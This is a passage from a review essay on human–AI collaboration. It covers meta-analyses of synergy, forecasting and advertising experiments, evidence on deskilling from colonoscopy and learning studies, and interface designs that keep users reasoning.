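On average, both reviews found augmentation without synergy. The two figures for 2026 come from largely different experiments, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show how far the AI was ahead of people.

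*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of cognitive delegation. The researchers set the criteria and the main analyses in advance, and AI agents did nearly everything else. The agents started from database searches and earlier reviews and followed citations to 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, then extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The agents repeat the process on a schedule, so the results change as new studies appear.

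A second AI, from a different company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. These samples are small, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different companies may make similar mistakes. The agents' results resemble those of the 2024 review, which people carried out, and this is somewhat reassuring.

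The results behind these averages vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 94 percent of the variation in the 2026 synergy results reflects factors other than sampling chance, such as differences in the tasks, people and AI. When they excluded eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The figure for augmentation may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

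The synergy comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will probably still score higher in any given experiment by luck, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. The bias is small when one is much better than the other.

### The stronger party

In the 2024 review, the benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI across several tasks.

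| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit Fügener and colleagues' finding that people who were less accurate than their AI had weak metaknowledge. But the AI raised people's scores by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by only 9 on the birds. People with AI still did not outperform the AI alone on the reviews, partly because people started 18 points behind it.

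These figures still give the explanation some support, because the AI helped people remove a larger share of their errors on the task they already did well. Working alone, people made 19 errors per 100 birds and 45 per 100 reviews. With the AI's help, they made 9 fewer on the birds and 14 fewer on the reviews.

*AutoAnalysis* found the same pattern for augmentation, with people gaining more from AI when it outperformed them. If the manager's system explains sales better than she does, she should expect to do better with it than alone, but she should expect to do better than the system only if she can tell which of its answers to reject.

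### Advice and division of labour

These averages are weak evidence about delegation because in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Usually each had already produced, or could have produced, a complete answer. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so little data the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87.

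*AutoAnalysis* has more evidence on this point. Experiments in which the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, showed more augmentation and synergy than those in which they didn't. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences would probably appear by chance. Experimenters may also divide the work mainly in tasks that divide easily. The result therefore doesn't establish that dividing the work causes the improvement, but it is a good reason to run experiments that assign the same task to teams that divide the work and teams that don't.

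The manager's arrangement has elements of both. She divides the labour by giving the system the cleaning and modelling, but it returns advice on the whole question. The averages are probably a fair guide to her last step, accepting or rejecting the recommendation, but they are little help in judging whether she was right to let the system choose the tables.

Her task also falls between the two kinds that the 2024 review compares. About 85 percent of the review's results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. On these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On tasks in which people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, people with AI did better than either alone (0.19), but this gain could be due to chance. Deciding whether to cut a price is a choice between fixed options, but working out why sales fell is more open-ended.

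Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

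Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both, the pair did better (*g* = 0.30), though this estimate is based on 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. Perhaps people need to see which explanations accompany wrong answers before they can use them to judge new ones. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it could differ from the others in other ways.

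Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. That may be true of tasks with quick and accurate feedback. But they also note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. The manager's feedback is both delayed and noisy, so the pessimistic averages may be closer to the truth for her.

### When a person must decide anyway

Synergy can be the wrong goal if the AI couldn't be left to work alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this in their 2024 review, recommending augmentation as a measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, because they needed a separate score for each. The manager's job includes such tasks, since she can't write the queries and her system can't phone a retailer.

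*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* adds that synergy is only relative to how well the person and the AI each do alone. Suppose a person is right 30 percent of the time, an AI 35 percent and the two together 40 percent. They have achieved synergy, but nobody should act on their answers. The measure also leaves out the resources needed for the improvement. A company might reasonably refuse to double the time its managers spend on each decision to be right in one more case out of 100.

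These objections limit what can be concluded from synergy, but comparing the person and AI together with the AI alone is still useful, even where the person has the final say. A manager who must approve every price change can still accept everything the system recommends. If doing so would have led to better decisions, her judgment was making them worse, and her company would want to know. Comparing her only with unaided managers would not reveal this.

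Such a comparison should count the cost of errors as well as their number. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including a person may be worthwhile if she prevents rare but very expensive mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average. For the manager's company, a wrong price cut could be such a mistake.

### Advertisements with an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) report one of the largest experiments on delegation itself. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 2,234 people either a human partner or an AI agent, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners shared a screen where both could write text, choose or generate pictures, and send messages. The AI, based on GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement.

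People with an AI partner each submitted 50 percent more advertisements than people with a human partner, although a pair of people still produced more in total. Separate raters scored the advertisements from 1 to 7. Text made with the AI scored 0.32 points higher than text made by two people, but images made with the AI scored 0.14 points lower.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Each extra point of text quality went with about 3.5 percent more clicks. The AI teams' text scored only a third of a point higher, which by this estimate would mean about 1 percent more clicks, an effect easy to miss in the overall comparison.

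People delegated somewhat more to the AI than to each other. The AI did 58 percent of the text work on average, whereas a human partner did half, by definition, because both partners were people. Among people with an AI partner, delegating more was associated with slightly better text, with a gain of only 0.3 points between delegating none of the writing and all of it. It was also associated with more uniform text and fewer advertisements. Delegation had no clear link to image quality, but this is weak evidence about delegating images because Ju and Aral measured only how much of the *text* the partner produced.

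How people directed the AI may have mattered as much as how much they delegated. Those who devoted more of their messages to the content and planning of the work made advertisements with better text and images. This would fit the idea that people can hand over execution while keeping governance. But the researchers did not randomly assign communication styles or levels of delegation, and people who are good at advertising may give better instructions.

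The experiment shows what happened when an AI replaced a human colleague. For the manager, the equivalent would be comparing the analytics system with the analyst she could have asked instead. No person or AI worked alone in the experiment, so it did not measure augmentation or synergy.

### Forecasts and business problems

Forecasts are closer to the manager's decision, and they can eventually be checked against the outcome. The Harvard Business Review article *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 executives and managers saw the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast the price a month ahead. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), they made their first forecasts privately. Half then discussed the question with colleagues and half consulted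 ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again.

People who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Discussion with colleagues made people more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative, detailed answers reassured people but lacked the scepticism a colleague would have shown.

Another possible reason is that ChatGPT's own forecasts were too high. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models overestimate how much trends in share prices will continue, are too optimistic about returns and give ranges that are too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so executives who accepted a forecast of further rises would have become more optimistic whatever its tone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a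 preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told the AI to be overconfident, so an overconfident manner is not enough to make forecasts worse.

The result also depends on one company's share price. If Nvidia had risen sharply in the following month, the same optimism would have looked like good judgment. An experiment needs many unrelated questions to separate skill from luck.

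*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot study of 77 people, who worked in teams of three but made their own forecasts. The study used 30 forecasting questions on business, economics and international relations from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Scores measured the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" would score 25.

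People without AI scored 14.7, while four AI models working alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the people who had an AI into three groups according to how they used it:

| How people used the AI | People | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Explored the question with it, back and forth | 9 | 3.8 |

Weighted by group size, people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people alone and far worse than the AI alone, as in the two reviews. The nine people in the middle group did worse than if they had answered "50 percent" every time. Their result should worry the manager, who might well suspect the competitor's price already and ask the system to confirm it.

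Ming emphasises the last group, whose members scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. But she assigned people to groups after watching how they worked, and the two extreme groups had only nine members each. Polymarket's odds, which scored 3.5 on these questions, are public, so the most curious forecasters may have looked them up. It is also unclear why people who "adopted" the AI's answers did so much worse than the AI. Ming treats the comparison between groups as descriptive and is planning a larger experiment.

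A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better business result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of bakeries in which AI support improved forecasts of the next day's sales and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. Perhaps the bakeries made fewer extra loaves and sold out earlier. Whether they made better decisions depends on whether the savings from less waste exceeded the profit lost on missed sales.

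People with AI sometimes do worse than people alone. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which consultants with AI completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster than consultants without it when the tasks suited the AI. On a business problem just outside the AI's abilities, their answers were correct 19 percentage points less often. McGlauflin (2023) reports in Fortune that consultants given 30 minutes of instruction on using ChatGPT and on its limits did worse on that problem than those given none, and attributes this to overconfidence.

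### As the AI gets better

A current model might easily do the task that the consultants' AI failed at in 2023. AI has quickly overtaken experts on many well-defined tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, on which experts scored 65 percent and the best model 39 percent. Models outscored the experts within about a year.

By late 2025, the evidence on whether AI systems could forecast as well as human experts was mixed. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites a public tournament in which expert forecasters beat AI systems by a significant margin. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a system whose results on ForecastBench, a widely used test, were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

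If the pattern in the 2024 review holds, better AI should make augmentation larger and synergy rarer. This could happen even if people used AI as well as they do now, because the AI alone would be harder to beat. The average loss relative to the better of the person or AI alone did grow from −0.23 to −0.35 between the two reviews, but the margins of error overlap and the experiments covered different tasks.

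Published experiments also lag well behind the technology. *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and Ju and Aral's 2026 paper reports on an AI from 2024. The AI's weakness with images may already have been fixed, so a manager who kept the images for herself because of that result could be keeping the wrong part of the job. A company that wants to know whether its managers improve on its current system would have to test the system alone, on the company's own questions, each time the model changes.

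## What repeated delegation does to the user's own skill

After two years of asking the system why sales fell, the manager might be worse at thinking of reasons herself. She would then add less to its answers than she does now.

People keep many skills only by using them. When sales fall, the system now supplies the possible causes, so the manager practises reading explanations but not coming up with them. While the system works, her decisions may look as good as ever. The loss shows if the system goes down or somebody tests her without it. It also matters when the system gives a wrong explanation, but then she may not realise that anything is missing.

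Doing badly without a system doesn't prove that someone has lost skill. In the older experiments on automation, people may have done worse after the system failed only because they had lost track of the situation.

Losing a skill also differs from never learning it. A senior analyst who stops writing queries may get slower at it, while a trainee who has never written one may never learn how. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use hide this difference, because they record how people use existing skills far more readily than whether they form new ones.

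### Four measures of dependence

Di Santi and Florida propose four measures to tell whether people gain from AI without getting worse at the task unaided. They start from three scores: the person alone (*P*), the AI alone (*A*) and the two together (*T*). In their example, an operator looking for the cause of a technical fault scores 0.70 alone, the AI scores 0.80 alone, and the two together score 0.92.

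| Measure | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Amplification Index (the gain) | (*T* − the higher of *P* and *A*) ÷ the higher of *P* and *A* | 0.12 ÷ 0.80 = 0.15 |
| Dependency Ratio | *A* ÷ *T* | 0.80 ÷ 0.92 = 0.87 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − *A* ÷ *T* | 0.13 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | Change in *P* ÷ time between two tests | Needs a second test |

The operator and the AI together do 15 percent better than the AI alone, but a dependency ratio of 0.87 falls in the range that Di Santi and Florida label "AI-dominated". They conclude that a gain doesn't guarantee a balanced partnership. That is true, but the ratio can't show it. When the AI is the stronger party, the gain is *T*/*A* − 1, and therefore

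dependency ratio = *A*/*T* = 1 ÷ (1 + gain).

A gain of 0.15 gives a ratio of 0.87 whatever the person did. The reliance index is 1 minus the ratio, so three of the four measures contain the same information.

None of the three indicates how much reasoning the person did. Suppose two managers use a system that is right 80 percent of the time, and both match its accuracy. One copies every answer, while the other works through every question, corrects ten errors and changes ten right answers to wrong ones. Both have a dependency ratio of 1. A manager who ignores the system and scores 70 percent has a ratio of 1.14, so she looks more dependent than the one who copies.

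The labels also penalise accurate AI. A ratio between 0.5 and 0.8 counts as "balanced collaboration", but if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a perfect team has a ratio of 0.9, which is above that range.

The drift rate is more useful because it requires testing people with the AI switched off. If the manager's unaided score falls from 0.70 to 0.64 over six months, her drift is −0.01 a month. To interpret that figure, her company would need to compare it with the change in similar people who worked without AI over the same period. A trainee whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.45 has a positive drift, which the framework counts as amplification, even if she would have reached 0.60 by doing the work herself.

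### A simulated workforce

Di Santi and Florida tried out their measures on 1,000 simulated workers. Each worker has six skills, scored from 0 to 1, and faces random tasks that require some of those skills. Doing a task alone improves the skills it uses. Doing it with AI improves them at about a fiftieth of that rate, and relying on AI repeatedly also makes skills decline. Periodically, the simulation switches the AI off and records how well the workers do without it.

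The table shows one of the three main settings, averaged over 20 runs.

| Workers' policy | Gain | Dependency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always use AI | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Mix AI and independent work | −0.028 | 1.029 |
| Use as little AI as possible | −0.265 | 1.481 |

Despite its name, the dependency ratio doesn't measure dependence. It is highest for the workers who use AI least. Di Santi and Florida explain that a value above 1 means the worker and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, not that people rely on it heavily.

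The drift rate was close to zero under all three policies, even though the workers who always used AI had hardly any skill left. This is probably because the researchers calculated the rate at the end of each run, when skills had stopped changing. A worker with no skill left to lose has a drift rate of zero, so the framework would count her ability as preserved.

No policy beat the AI. Even when Di Santi and Florida let workers who mixed AI and independent work keep all their skill, the gain was −0.021. They take this to suggest that preserving skill is not enough. But their rules make an assisted answer exactly as good as the AI's, so a skilled worker adds nothing to it. Their results also imply that the AI scored 1.0 in these runs, apparently the highest possible score, so no policy could have beaten it.

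They then tried 2,640 combinations of settings, including different levels of AI reliability, and still found no gain. With a less reliable AI, workers could in principle have gained by keeping only the tasks they did better than the AI, but no rule in the paper makes them choose tasks that way. The paper reports a best result of about −0.068 from these runs, which is hard to reconcile with the better results in its earlier tables.

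Finally, they added a term for the person's contribution, so that an assisted answer scores

*A* + α*PA*,

where α sets how much the person's skill adds. Now 556 of 1,215 runs (46 percent) beat both parties. This also follows from the rule, because an assisted answer now beats the AI's by a proportion of α*P*. If α is 0.25 and the person scores 0.65, the assisted answer is 16 percent better by definition.

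No gain appeared when the AI scored 0.9. Di Santi and Florida attribute this to the difficulty of beating a strong AI, but α*P* does not depend on how good the AI is, so some other part of the model, such as a cap on scores, must be responsible.

The paper states that its simulation does not estimate how much skill real people lose. The simulation also can't show that people lose any, because the decline is one of its rules.

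### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the colon with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen and switched it on or off at random from day to day.

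In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

A change in patients or workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which was about as long. Doctors with more patients might have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they looked. The patients were also slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

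The detection rate *with* AI, 25.3 percent, is the most puzzling figure. Across 20 earlier trials, similar tools had raised detection by about eight points on average. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their rate with it should have been well above the original 28.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors' unaided work had already deteriorated. That is possible, but the Polish figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

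Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience also seem unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. If so, the doctors' attention had changed more than their skill, and that attention might recover once the AI was gone.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. In 5,013 colonoscopies, they recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

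| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did detectably worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they did not learn to find more without it. Their apparent improvement from 31.9 to 36.3 percent disappears after allowing for differences between doctors, because some doctors with low rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

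This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm in Poland may have been temporary.

Accountants are a closer comparison for the sales manager than doctors are. Yao cites a 2023 study in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that reliance on automated software at an accounting firm had eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still accountable for.

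### Learning less in the first place

The evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice is stronger. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some used ordinary GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest had no AI.

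Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students who got hints solved 127 percent more practice problems, then did about as well on the test as students who had practised alone. Success in practice did not show how much either group had learned.

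Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers did two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on what the tasks had involved.

The engineers with AI scored about 50 percent and those without it about 65 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the other group's score. Both sources instead describe the AI group's score as 17 percent lower. On average, the engineers with AI learned less, and the AI didn't save them a significant amount of time.

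How engineers used the AI seems to have mattered. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect that people who learn quickly also ask better questions.

The harm shows up only in comparison with people who worked without AI. Nobody in either experiment necessarily lost a skill. The engineers who used AI knew more about Trio afterwards than before, so a drift rate would have been positive for them too.

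Both experiments were short, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same effect over several years in ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require using an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

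To test whether students still learned as much while saving time, the researchers used questions that a college placement test had assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of a right answer on a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, enough to lower a 60 percent success rate to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85 percent. This reversal is hard to explain without AI, since a worse curriculum or weaker students would have lowered the odds in both settings.

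The size of the effect is much less certain. The margin of error for the supervised questions runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds. The researchers could not see who used AI, and the data on study time and test results come from different groups of students. They therefore can't tell whether the students who hurried through their practice were the ones who did badly.

### When practice with AI may help

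Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for habits that AI use might produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. He compared ordinary users with those who had reached the finals of two elite contests that forbid AI.

Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved less. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of about 300. Yao calls this "erosion", by which he means slower growth in skill rather than loss of existing skill. He found no clear relationship among users who had reached the elite contests.

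In one of those contests, newer programmers whose practice had shifted further toward these habits did slightly better. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with their team solving about 0.16 more problems, where the average was 4.8. Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and the qualifying rounds, which don't allow AI, mostly select the second group.

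That would fit the engineers who asked conceptual questions, but the evidence for it is thin. The contest result is based on 67 newer programmers, and the timing of the change in habits does not closely match the release of AI tools. Yao describes the difference between ordinary and elite users as suggestive, partly because many elite users stopped practising on the site and dropped out of the comparison.

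Other studies that Yao cites also suggest that people can learn from AI. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI later outperformed colleagues who had never had it, when both groups worked without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their work was more often either good or poor. Perhaps some had learned from the AI's drafts and others had only handed them in. The sales manager is a beginner at analysis, so she may be more like the junior lawyers, however well she knows her region.

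### The skills that checking requires

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers report learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. Since not every skill is worth keeping, this may be a good exchange.

AI also lets people do things they would never have learned to do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 37 percent of 331 surveyed Microsoft developers described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. The manager's database queries are another example.

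Losing routine skills matters when AI makes mistakes that only a skilled person would catch, although Yao accepts that the loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. Choudhuri similarly argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. The skills most worth keeping are therefore the ones people use to judge AI's work.

For a business analysis, these probably include:

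- thinking of causes that the system hasn't tested, such as full warehouses or a holiday
- knowing what the company's figures mean, for example whether "sales" counts orders or shipments
- choosing a fair comparison, such as the same quarter a year earlier
- sensing when a number is too large or too small to be true
- telling "bought less after" from "bought less because of"

The manager needs no programming for any of these, and can leave the arithmetic and charts to the system. But people may acquire some of this judgment by doing the work they want to hand over. For example, knowing SQL or spreadsheets helped analysts follow ChatGPT's Python code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap between engineers with and without AI was largest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to find the AI's mistakes.

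Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) say that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. One expects never to be as good as someone who grew up without AI. These are impressions rather than measurements of skill, but they come from people who may later have to check an AI's work without having done much of that kind of work themselves.

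A company that tests its managers with the system switched off should therefore test the skills they need to supervise it. A manager who cannot write a query may still be able to supervise a system that writes them. It would be better to give her last quarter's figures and ask what could explain the fall, which comparison she would want to see, and whom she would phone. The company could compare her answers with those of managers who had not yet started using the system, and repeat the test with both groups a year later.

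## Designs that keep the user reasoning

A company that wants its managers to keep their judgment can also change the system so that they have to use it before or while the system answers. The system could make the sales manager commit to an answer first, make her wait, or ask her questions. All of these designs take effort. Most experiments measure whether people then reject more of the AI's mistakes, which doesn't show that they are right more often.

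### Answering before the AI does

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think analytically when making a decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such functions also help people resist bad advice from an AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In 75 percent of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove.

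In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
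| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time in the ordinary designs and 48 percent in the forcing designs. Forcing helped, but people still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably from each other.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because people also rejected more good advice. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so the averages in the table imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 percent.

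Buçinca and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation between ratings and results, and it could partly arise because trusting people both like these systems more and follow them more. The average rating for "I would like to use this system frequently" was only slightly lower for the forcing designs (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), and the difference could be due to chance.

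The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct choices, with both ingredients right, from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

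More recent experiments use language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw either good or bad advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random, and could change their answers. Some people got the plain advice. Others got it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted in red, or as an argument that left them to work out the answer it supported. These changes made people follow bad advice less often, but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment measures only what the changes add to that requirement.

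Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use AI. Their 393 participants read documents about chemical contamination in a town, then wrote an essay justifying a decision. Participants could use a chatbot that had all the documents during the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The essay scores mainly reflect how many valid arguments people made.

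| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays, though no two groups differed significantly. With 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot did clearly worse than those who had it from the start. The effect of when people got the chatbot therefore depended on how much time they had, and this interaction was statistically significant.

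Even with 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late scored no higher than those who never had it. But their essays were less one-sided and had about as many arguments, so the chatbot may have shown them points against their own view. The manager can reasonably think first and ask the system afterwards if she has an afternoon, but if her boss wants an answer in ten minutes, thinking first could leave her with an unfinished analysis and no time to use the system's.

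The benefit of thinking first may also appear only later. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites an experiment in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model. They did no better at the time, but gained the most on a later task without the model.

### Delays and advice on request

A delay keeps people reasoning only if they use it to think. In the meal experiment, people could study the picture while they waited. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. The chatbot took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each reply. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how people worked with the chatbot, including how often they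 wrote prompts or copied text. But people who waited only 2 seconds rated its output as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, and many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted mistakes, but a delay that makes an answer seem more carefully considered could make the manager less likely to question it. Delays can also discourage exploration. Tan and colleagues cite a study of interactive charts in which adding half a second to every action led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations.

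The simulated AI was changed to give advice only on request, but chatbots normally work that way already. This evidently isn't enough, since people who could choose whether to consult the AI still accepted many wrong answers in the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave and the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. A button for requesting explanations might help more in an analytics system that currently shows them automatically, because the manager could look at the figures first.

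### Questions about the plan

Users can question an AI's plan before they get attached to a result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had put errors into three of the plans, such as a faulty step in the plan for analysing reviews of an app. One group had to name an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

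People who named assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the what-if questions, although people found the what-if questions more helpful. Neither group differed detectably from people who got no questions, and asking both kinds didn't help further.

A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It associates naming assumptions with *less* accurate reviews than having no questions. But it also reverses the order of all four groups and shows people as more accurate on the faulty plans, when they were less accurate. This could be because the analysis predicted wrong reviews instead of right ones, in which case it would support naming assumptions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

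*AI Watchdog* cites a design closer to the manager's problem, in which a system splits a data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that the user can edit. The design made users better at checking and steering the analysis. An assumption the manager can change, such as which quarter to compare with, may help her more than a question about the whole plan.

### Prompts to plan the work

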